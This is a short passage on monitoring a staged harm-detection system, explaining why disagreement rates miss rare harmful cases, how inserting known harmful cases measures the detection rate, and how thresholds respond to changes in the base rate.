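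The rate of disagreement is also insensitive to rare harm. If one case in 1,000 is harmful and stage 1 starts missing all of them, the rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. The designer can instead insert known harmful cases into the traffic, with safeguards to prevent damage. With 60 such cases a month, a fall in detection from 90% to 70% would raise the expected number of misses from 6 to 18.

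Thresholds don't need to be reset after every change. When harm is rare, multiplying the base rate by some factor shifts the best thresholds about as much as multiplying the cost of a miss by the same factor. In the earlier gated example with uncertain costs, keeping the old thresholds raises the loss by roughly 20% after a threefold change and by two thirds or more after a tenfold change.
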